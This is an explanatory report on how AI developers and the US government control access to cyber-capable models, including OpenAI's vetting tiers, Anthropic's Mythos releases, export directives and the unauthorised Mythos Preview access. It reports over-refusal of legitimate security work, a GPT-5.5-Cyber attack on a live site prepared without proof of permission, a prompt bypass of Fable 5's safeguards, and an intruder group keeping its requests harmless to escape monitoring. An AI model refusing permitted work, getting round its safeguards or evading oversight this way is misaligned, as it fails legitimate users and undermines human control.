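A small number of Red customers were already testing GPT-6 Cyber in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI is set to preview GPT 6 Cyber*. OpenAI released it on 5 November. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI also claims that the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If so, customers without approval now have a model that is less capable at most cyber tasks, as well as more likely to refuse them.

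### Identity, logins and networks

OpenAI has to know who an applicant is and check that the same person or organisation is still using the account. Individuals must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a login that resists phishing (tricking people into entering their details on a fake website).

A hardware security key provides such a login. It is a small device holding a secret that never leaves it, and it responds only to the genuine website. OpenAI requires individuals to register at least one and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. It announced in August that the rule would take effect on 1 September, but its help page gives existing users until 1 October. A hardware key makes it much harder to steal a login remotely, though the owner can still hand the key to a colleague.

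Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which lets employees log in to all their work services with one company account. In May, OpenAI was willing to accept an organisation's own statement that this login resisted phishing.

By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole an API key would therefore have to send requests from one of those addresses to use it. The list does much less to stop a dishonest employee of the customer.

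Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI said in May that under Trusted Access it would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment, attempts to stay hidden in a system, and attacks on other people's systems. Some safeguards remain even with Red. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

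A model can't easily verify that a user has permission to attack a system. In OpenAI's example, a one-line request to attack a live website included no proof of permission, and GPT-5.5-Cyber still prepared the attack. The rule against attacking other people's systems therefore seems to depend heavily on choosing honest users and monitoring them.

### What happens to an applicant?

Suppose a company that makes hospital software wants to use GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in its own products. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out most of the steps:

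1. An employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills, the work it plans and the account it will use.
2. Persona, a verification service, emails the company's contact to check the business. OpenAI then carries out its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
3. OpenAI decides whether the company may have Blue, Red or both. GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval on top of Red, and buying a contract does not guarantee either.
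4. The company enforces single sign-on, supplies its network addresses and sets up an API project used only for internal security work. Daybreak is off at first, so the owner of the company's account has to turn it on for that project.
5. Staff send a trial request. OpenAI suggests asking for an exploit for the same React flaw it used in its May examples, to run only on a local machine.

Once approved, the company can begin work, but OpenAI's systems may still block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber also sends more frequent check-ins to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

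A hospital supplier that didn't want OpenAI to store any of its data would have to ask for this separately. It would generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check the requests for misuse.

If an employee changes jobs, the company can remove that person's access without closing the whole account. OpenAI can also withdraw access. An individual loses approval after turning off the required account security or no longer having a qualifying key. To regain it, the user has to correct the problem, verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

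OpenAI's verification process also had a technical fault, and some individual accounts had apparently been using Blue after a faulty check. OpenAI could not withdraw their access until it noticed the problem. After correcting the fault, it removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not promise to restore their access.

### The programmes compared

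The table shows the main terms for each programme. OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic on how it vets and monitors users.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who decides | What is relaxed | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations whose software many others rely on | Anthropic, which worked with the US government on the rollout | Early use of Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted | Data kept for 30 days with Mythos 5 |
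| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations that apply and pass | Anthropic | Some of Fable's cybersecurity blocks, through Mythos | Unclear for Mythos 5.2 |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | OpenAI | Filters on some general-purpose models | OpenAI monitors use; zero data retention needs a separate request |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with few individual exceptions | OpenAI | Refusals on newer general models; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | As for Blue |
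| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | OpenAI | Refusals on OpenAI's strongest cyber model | As for Red, with more check-ins on high-risk requests |

### A small circle or many defenders?

OpenAI presented its approach as the more open one. In June it argued that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", because defenders everywhere have software to protect. It objected similarly to government approval of early customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, accepting this as a short-term step but not wanting it to become "the long-term default".

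OpenAI seems at first to offer wider access. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts the few companies that could use Mythos Preview with the thousands of developers who were getting access to OpenAI's security model. Boehm complained that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

However, OpenAI was offering thousands of people a more permissive version of a model that was already public, while Anthropic was offering a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI also began with small groups when it released stronger cyber models. According to CyberMaterial, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber first went to about 30 partners, fewer than Anthropic had at the start of Glasswing. GPT-6 Cyber also began with a limited number of customers.

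Anthropic moved the other way when it opened Fable to the public and expanded its verification programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a filtered model widely and keep their least restricted models for organisations they have checked. They disagree less about whether to restrict access than OpenAI's statements suggest, though they may still differ on how many organisations to approve and how quickly.

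Wider access helps because no developer knows every organisation that has important software to protect. But a small group of users is easier to check. With thousands of users, a developer has to rely more on standard checks like the one OpenAI had to correct. The best group size depends on how good those checks are, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

The size of the restricted model's advantage also matters. In a test by Anthropic on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Defenders without Mythos would miss some flaws, but these figures suggest that a slightly weaker model with fewer safeguards could still find many of the flaws that Mythos finds.

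Some organisations may do better to hire a security firm than to learn to use these models themselves. OpenAI gives access to firms such as Accenture, PwC and CrowdStrike, which use the models on behalf of their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the approved firm keeps the access and agrees the limits of the work with its customer. A hospital can therefore benefit without receiving a login. But the security firm becomes a valuable target because it has both the model and access to many customers' systems.

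Cost can exclude defenders too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. The subsidy addresses part of the complaint about concentration, provided OpenAI also approves these groups for models useful to them.

### Complaints about weaker tools

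In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber were partly OpenAI's response to this. The company acknowledged that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber had frustrated researchers by persistently refusing requests. That model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the same test.

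By November some researchers were complaining that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says on its help page that it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Astra, and suggests that they use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna until then.

The complaint gained support when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its stricter limits would hinder some legitimate research and said the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

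OpenAI had reasons for the limits. In an internal test on recently published flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In early tests, the new models were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules. This evidence supports tighter limits for the general public, but it is less clear why identified Blue users should face the same ones.

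Independent researchers cannot apply to move up to Red. In August OpenAI said approved individuals could have either tier. By late November it accepted Red applications only from organisations, though a few individuals had access as an exception. A skilled researcher who works alone may therefore have weaker tools than a less skilled one at an approved company.

Anthropic faced similar complaints about its handling of harmless requests. Diane Penn, its head of product management, acknowledged that Fable 5 would send some harmless requests to the older model, and Anthropic said it would refine the filters over time. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. If the safeguards are still just as strong, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

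### What happens to users' data?

Anthropic's 30-day rule also worried some customers because paying users of earlier models could opt out of data retention, an option iTnews describes as a requirement in regulated industries. Anthropic replied that it would not train models on the data and would delete it after 30 days. It wanted the data so it could detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms.

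Anthropic seems to have relaxed the rule since then. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI told customers they could still opt out of having its models trained on their Daybreak use.

A developer may still store a customer's data for security checks after the customer opts out of training. If the customer uses the model to find flaws in its own systems, the stored requests and answers may describe weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Developers need some record of what users do to notice misuse, but they have to protect that record as carefully as the model.

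## What part do governments play in deciding who gets access?

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early users. The US government was already testing new models, but only by agreement. By May five leading American developers were giving early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June the government began to influence who else could use the models.

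### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of it deals with cyber defence in general, but section 3 of the text, which is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the release of frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

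1. ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model";
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

A model counts as a covered frontier model if its cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that because the process is secret, developers of strong cyber models will have to ask the government whether their models qualify. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

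The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they then have it before the public does. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Several agencies share the work. The most important decision belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War.

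| Body | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA, and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA | Design the testing process and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser | Advise on the design and on which models are covered |
| Commerce Department, through its standards institute NIST | Advises on the design |

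CAISI belongs to NIST, so the unit that had done the earlier testing got only an advisory part.

Developers can decline to take part, and section 3 cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers refuse, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. But the ban on licensing applies only to section 3, so the government can still require a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

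### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

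Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, even though the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the directive took effect immediately and, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
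| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The government approved its return to a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Fortune (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, so the government still had influence over the partner list after its legal order ended.

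The department had used export controls, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the first known use of its kind. It did so through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular item now needs a licence. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so a directive about exports could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. A digital agency's guide, Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), says the law was the Export Control Reform Act. The justification quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* fits the guide's account because it refers to "emerging and foundational technologies", the subject of the section the guide cites.

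The government was worried that somebody could get past Fable's safeguards. An export rule was a poor match for that problem because an American criminal could get past them as easily as a foreign one. The directive stopped both only because Anthropic could not tell American and foreign users apart.

### How good was the evidence?

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

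Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic then tested older models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

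Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, claimed that the action against Fable had no factual basis. That is a slight overstatement, because the bypass was real. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's tests do support the narrower criticism that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

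Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly wanted its product back. It says that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI would be a better source for this, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order.

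The officials' security case is stronger than the Amazon report makes it look. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would give anyone the abilities Anthropic was keeping from the public. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. When officials learned of a bypass three days after the launch, they could not be sure how far it went. They could lift a suspension later, but they could not take back an exploit once an attacker had it.

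This is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days while experts examined the bypass, but a weaker one for keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks, because Anthropic had already said in its 12 June statement that GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, could do the same thing. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to express concern.

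Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

The government got more from the dispute than a new filter. Anthropic promised to:

- give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards;
- notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks;
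- set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government. Earlier testing of safeguards could make later releases safer, but the government could have asked for it without taking a model offline.

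### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day the government let Mythos 5 partly return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited its first release at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly 20 partners got the model, that the government had approved each by name, and that no American company had launched a frontier model this way before.

The framework from the executive order did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. OpenAI described the process to Fortune (2026) as sharing names and getting feedback. The company accepted this only as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It considered the step the best route to wider availability within weeks.

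OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, about the average time needed to patch one serious flaw, so the 20 partners could not have done much to get ahead of attackers. The delay was probably more useful for testing. OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system, and planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch.

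It is hard to say how voluntary this was. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the latest models, while a White House official said it does not give approvals for companies' releases (CNBC report, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). No law required OpenAI to ask, but the request was harder to refuse because the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to shut down two models within hours.

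The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if developers cannot release their best models until officials approve the partners, the government controls distribution in practice, even though Congress has not passed a law. The article connects this to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, but under the executive order Gold Eagle only coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The argument is more convincing for OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

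### Who counts as a trusted partner?

Officials finished the framework around the start of August, about when the order required. They went through it with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives some of the framework's terms for the 30-day government review. Models have to stay in high-security environments, fewer employees can have access, and detailed logs record who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

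These rules cover the security of the model, but the criteria for trusted partners are much less clear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which organisations would qualify or whether foreign governments could. A company that wanted early access could not tell what it had to do to get it.

Many companies wanted to join the programme. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but that people outside the administration did not understand how the programme worked. The same month, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government had largely left open-source developers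 out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not seen.

Secrecy makes some sense for the cyber tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. An attacker might also learn from the questions which abilities worry the government most. Secrecy is harder to justify for the conditions a partner must meet. OpenAI publishes many of its conditions for Daybreak, and applicants still have to pass checks.

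As far as outsiders can tell, the criteria for the trusted-partner list were still secret in early December. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. They set dates for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates the White House announced did not include one for publishing the list or its criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own verification programmes, and it is unclear how often officials ask them to add or remove a customer.

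### Allies and foreign firms

Britain had unusually good access at first. In April, its AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The June directive treated British users like all other foreigners. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, as The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They did so for Fable 5, but foreign organisations in Anthropic's partner programme had to wait longer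 for Mythos 5, even though some of them protect software or infrastructure that people in many countries use.

In September AISI also lost early access for testing when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release. The reason was unclear at first, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Telegraph later reported that the White House had told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House had reversed the ban by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its November release.

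Washington's position has some logic, because every foreign body with access is another place from which a model's secrets could leak, and the United States cannot supervise that body as it can an American one. The State Department told The National, the newspaper Combs writes for, that protecting critical technologies is compatible with building American-led coalitions. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) gives a less generous reading, describing access to frontier models as a new instrument of American influence. In that reading, allies have to show how they can help the United States win the AI race.

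The case for excluding AISI is especially weak because it was testing the models, not just using them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the September decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Without AISI, the developers lose a tester that has found important things about their models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it depends on companies volunteering their models, and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But a British law would not by itself require the US government to let an American company hand over an unreleased model.

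Foreign firms risk losing models they rely on. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that the US government has shown it can order models withdrawn, while attackers and defenders increasingly depend on them. A British power company that used Fable to check its software would have lost the tool overnight in June. It could keep a weaker model as a backup, but attackers would not have to give up any of their own tools.

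### Does a government list make a release safer?

A government's intelligence agencies may have evidence that a developer lacks, such as signs that a hostile state has got into a company's network or that a supplier has hidden owners. Officials may also notice defenders that a developer would overlook. Developers have a commercial reason to favour large customers, and CNBC reported that their early users often included major businesses. The executive order calls for CISA to help provide cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

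Officials have political reasons to favour some companies over others. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, generally welcomed the order but warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that vague criteria gave the executive broad discretion that it could use against companies. Anthropic had already been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. There is no good evidence that this dispute caused the June directive, but secret criteria make that suspicion hard to disprove.

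Approving an organisation also does little to control the people inside it, who can share a login whether the government or Anthropic chose their employer. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview without approval was not on Anthropic's list, so a better list might not have kept it out. A list also doesn't restrict anyone who steals the model's weights, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

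The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The framework's rules on storage, logs and staff access are a sensible response, though outsiders can't check how well officials and companies follow them.

The list also does not control the foreign models that attackers might use instead. Officials are still negotiating separate restrictions on Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

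The GPT-5.6 Sol preview mainly changed who chose the customers. It probably gave OpenAI some useful extra time for testing, but OpenAI could have used that time without officials approving 20 customers. A federal list would do more for safety if partners also had to keep detailed logs and limit which employees could use the model, as the framework requires during the government's review. It is not publicly known whether partners have to do this.

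## How did outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, a small group of people began using Claude Mythos Preview without approval from Anthropic or the government. They reportedly got in through a firm that works for Anthropic, on the day Anthropic announced the model. In the two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had accidentally published confidential material twice.

### Two accidental exposures in March

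The first accident involved the system Anthropic uses to publish its website. Uploaded files were public unless staff marked them as private, which they had apparently forgotten to do for some files. Anyone who knew how to request these files from the system could get them without logging in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible this way. Her figure came from Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the material for Fortune.

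Many of the files were unused images, banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives, and one image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most important file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic warned that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune alerted it, and blamed human error in setting up the system. It said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It also confirmed that the model existed, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "a step change" and that "early access customers" were already trying it. Some outsiders therefore had access to the model before Anthropic announced the restricted release.

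Five days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Developers download the tool from NPM, a platform for sharing and updating software. Anthropic appears to have uploaded all the original code there instead of only the finished version that computers run. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* reports 512,000 lines.

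The code was for the tool's "harness", the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does. A competitor could study the harness and copy its methods. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, was more concerned that the code revealed details of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes, which might help a skilled attacker get around safeguards. The leak did not include any model's weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

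Anthropic called this a packaging mistake, "not a security breach". Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the checks were inadequate. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so the company already had a warning.

Both accidents exposed confidential information, but neither let anyone use Mythos. They also may not have helped the April group. The files revealed the model's name 12 days early, but Anthropic announced the name on the day the group got in. Press accounts of the group's methods suggest it used a different leak.

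### What happened between 7 and 21 April?

Almost everything known about the unauthorised access comes from one article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. That person seems to have been involved, since Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that the source works for an Anthropic contractor and had the access the group used.

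Someone in that position knows how the group got in but also has a reason to make the episode sound harmless. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but much weaker evidence of when the access began or what the group had done with it before.

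Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its outside vendors' environments. On 22 April it told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic did not explicitly confirm in either statement that anyone had gained access, though the demonstration makes it very likely.

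The table gives the basis for each event. "Group's account" means that Bloomberg reported it from its source or from material the group supplied.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| 7 April | A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model | Group's account |
| 7 to 21 April | The group used the model regularly | Group's account |
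| By 21 April | The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration | Reported by Bloomberg |
| 21 April | Bloomberg published its article, and Anthropic said it was investigating | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| 22 April | Anthropic told CBS News it had found no breach beyond the vendor environment | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| 23 April | Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access | Later coverage, citing Bloomberg |

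Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the claim in the last entry to Bloomberg, whose article was from 21 April, so the entry does not show that the group still had access two days after the story broke. By its own account, the group therefore had access for about two weeks, and there seems to be no public record of when that access ended.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement named only Mythos Preview. If the claim is true, blocking access to Mythos alone would have left the group able to use the other models.

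### How did the group get in?

According to the group's account, which Bloomberg and other outlets reported, one member of the forum worked for a contractor and already had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems. SiliconANGLE describes the contractor as a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group says it then inferred where Mythos Preview was located from information leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic has confirmed only that it was looking into access through a vendor.

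IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known, and treats the case as an example of persistent risk from vendors and contractors. According to Underhill's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (2026), the group did not need to exploit a traditional software flaw. Mythos Preview's ability to find such flaws might not have helped Anthropic here, because the weakness seems to have been in access permissions.

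Outlets differ on the contractor's part. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* say the group used the worker's credentials, while Gizmodo and IANS refer more loosely to the worker's access. If the worker handed over a password or key, one person broke a basic rule, but if the worker's normal permissions also covered Mythos Preview, colleagues with the same permissions could probably have opened it too.

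It is also unclear who else used the model. Bloomberg describes members of an online forum, but Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened it up to "colleagues". That may be a loose word for the other forum members, or it could mean that several people at the contractor were involved. The Next Web reports that the worker was still employed there, but Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) says that the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which suggests they should have expired.

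Anthropic's own announcement dates the launch to 7 April, but some accounts get this wrong. Breached.company puts it on 10 April, and Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, puts it in February. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, writes that the group got in "just days after" the release, but later cites a report that it was the same day. These mistakes are a good reason to be careful with any detail that appears only in later articles.

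Jungco also notes that it was not clear which vendor was involved. Without the vendor's name, the public can't tell whether the firm had a contract to test Mythos Preview or had no reason to have access to it.

### Which protections should have stopped them?

Before a system lets someone use a model, it has to establish who the person is and then check whether that person may use that particular model. A contractor who evaluates one model may have no need for another, so permission to use the first should not give access to the second. With such a check in place, the system would have refused the group's request even though the group had worked out where Mythos Preview was.

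Underhill recommends giving outside workers only the permissions they need, and only for as long as a task lasts. He also suggests making the locations of restricted models harder to predict. This is worth doing but is weak protection by itself, since every approved user has to know the location and could pass it on.

If the contractor did have a good reason to use Mythos Preview, the check on models would not have helped, and the fault was letting others share the access. Each person should have a separate account and a login that is hard to pass on. A list of approved internet addresses, like the one OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Cyber, would have stopped forum members at home from sending requests directly, though they might still have gone through the contractor's computers.

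Shared accounts also make an investigation harder. If five people use one login, the record shows all their requests under one user, and investigators have to work out from other clues who sent each one.

Anthropic or the vendor might also have noticed the unusual use. A worker who suddenly starts using a model outside their assignment should trigger an alert, as should an account that several people use from different places. Filters for dangerous requests would have been less useful because the group reportedly asked for harmless things, so alerts also had to cover who was using the model and from where.

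It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic had spotted the group before Bloomberg's article. The company said it was investigating a report, which suggests it learned of the problem from the press. If so, the group had used the model regularly for two weeks without setting off an alert that anyone acted on.

Anthropic has since shown that it can shut out an intruder quickly. In October 2026 someone got into some of its sales, human resources and IT systems through another company's business software. Anthropic shut off the access and disabled the software the same day, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said the intruder did not reach model weights, source code or users' messages. Although this was a different kind of intrusion, it suggests that in April Anthropic was slow to notice the group rather than slow to cut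 off its access.

The Next Web argues that the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's more than it defeated Anthropic's security. It calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. This is reasonable, but it may understate Anthropic's responsibility. Anthropic chose the vendor and decided what the vendor's staff could access. If the vendor's requests went to servers that Anthropic controlled, Anthropic could also have checked there whether each user had permission to use Mythos Preview, however careless the vendor was.

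### What did the group do with the model?

The forum's members look for information about unreleased models, and the source told Bloomberg that they were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Gizmodo. The group said it used Mythos Preview for ordinary tasks, and The Decoder mentions building simple websites as a test. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

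Part of this is easy to believe, because people who planned to attack a bank would have had good reason not to show a journalist that they had the model. But Tom's Hardware offers a less innocent explanation for the simple websites. In its account, the group avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would not notice it and cut off its access. If so, the harmless requests are evidence that the group was careful, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in the long run.

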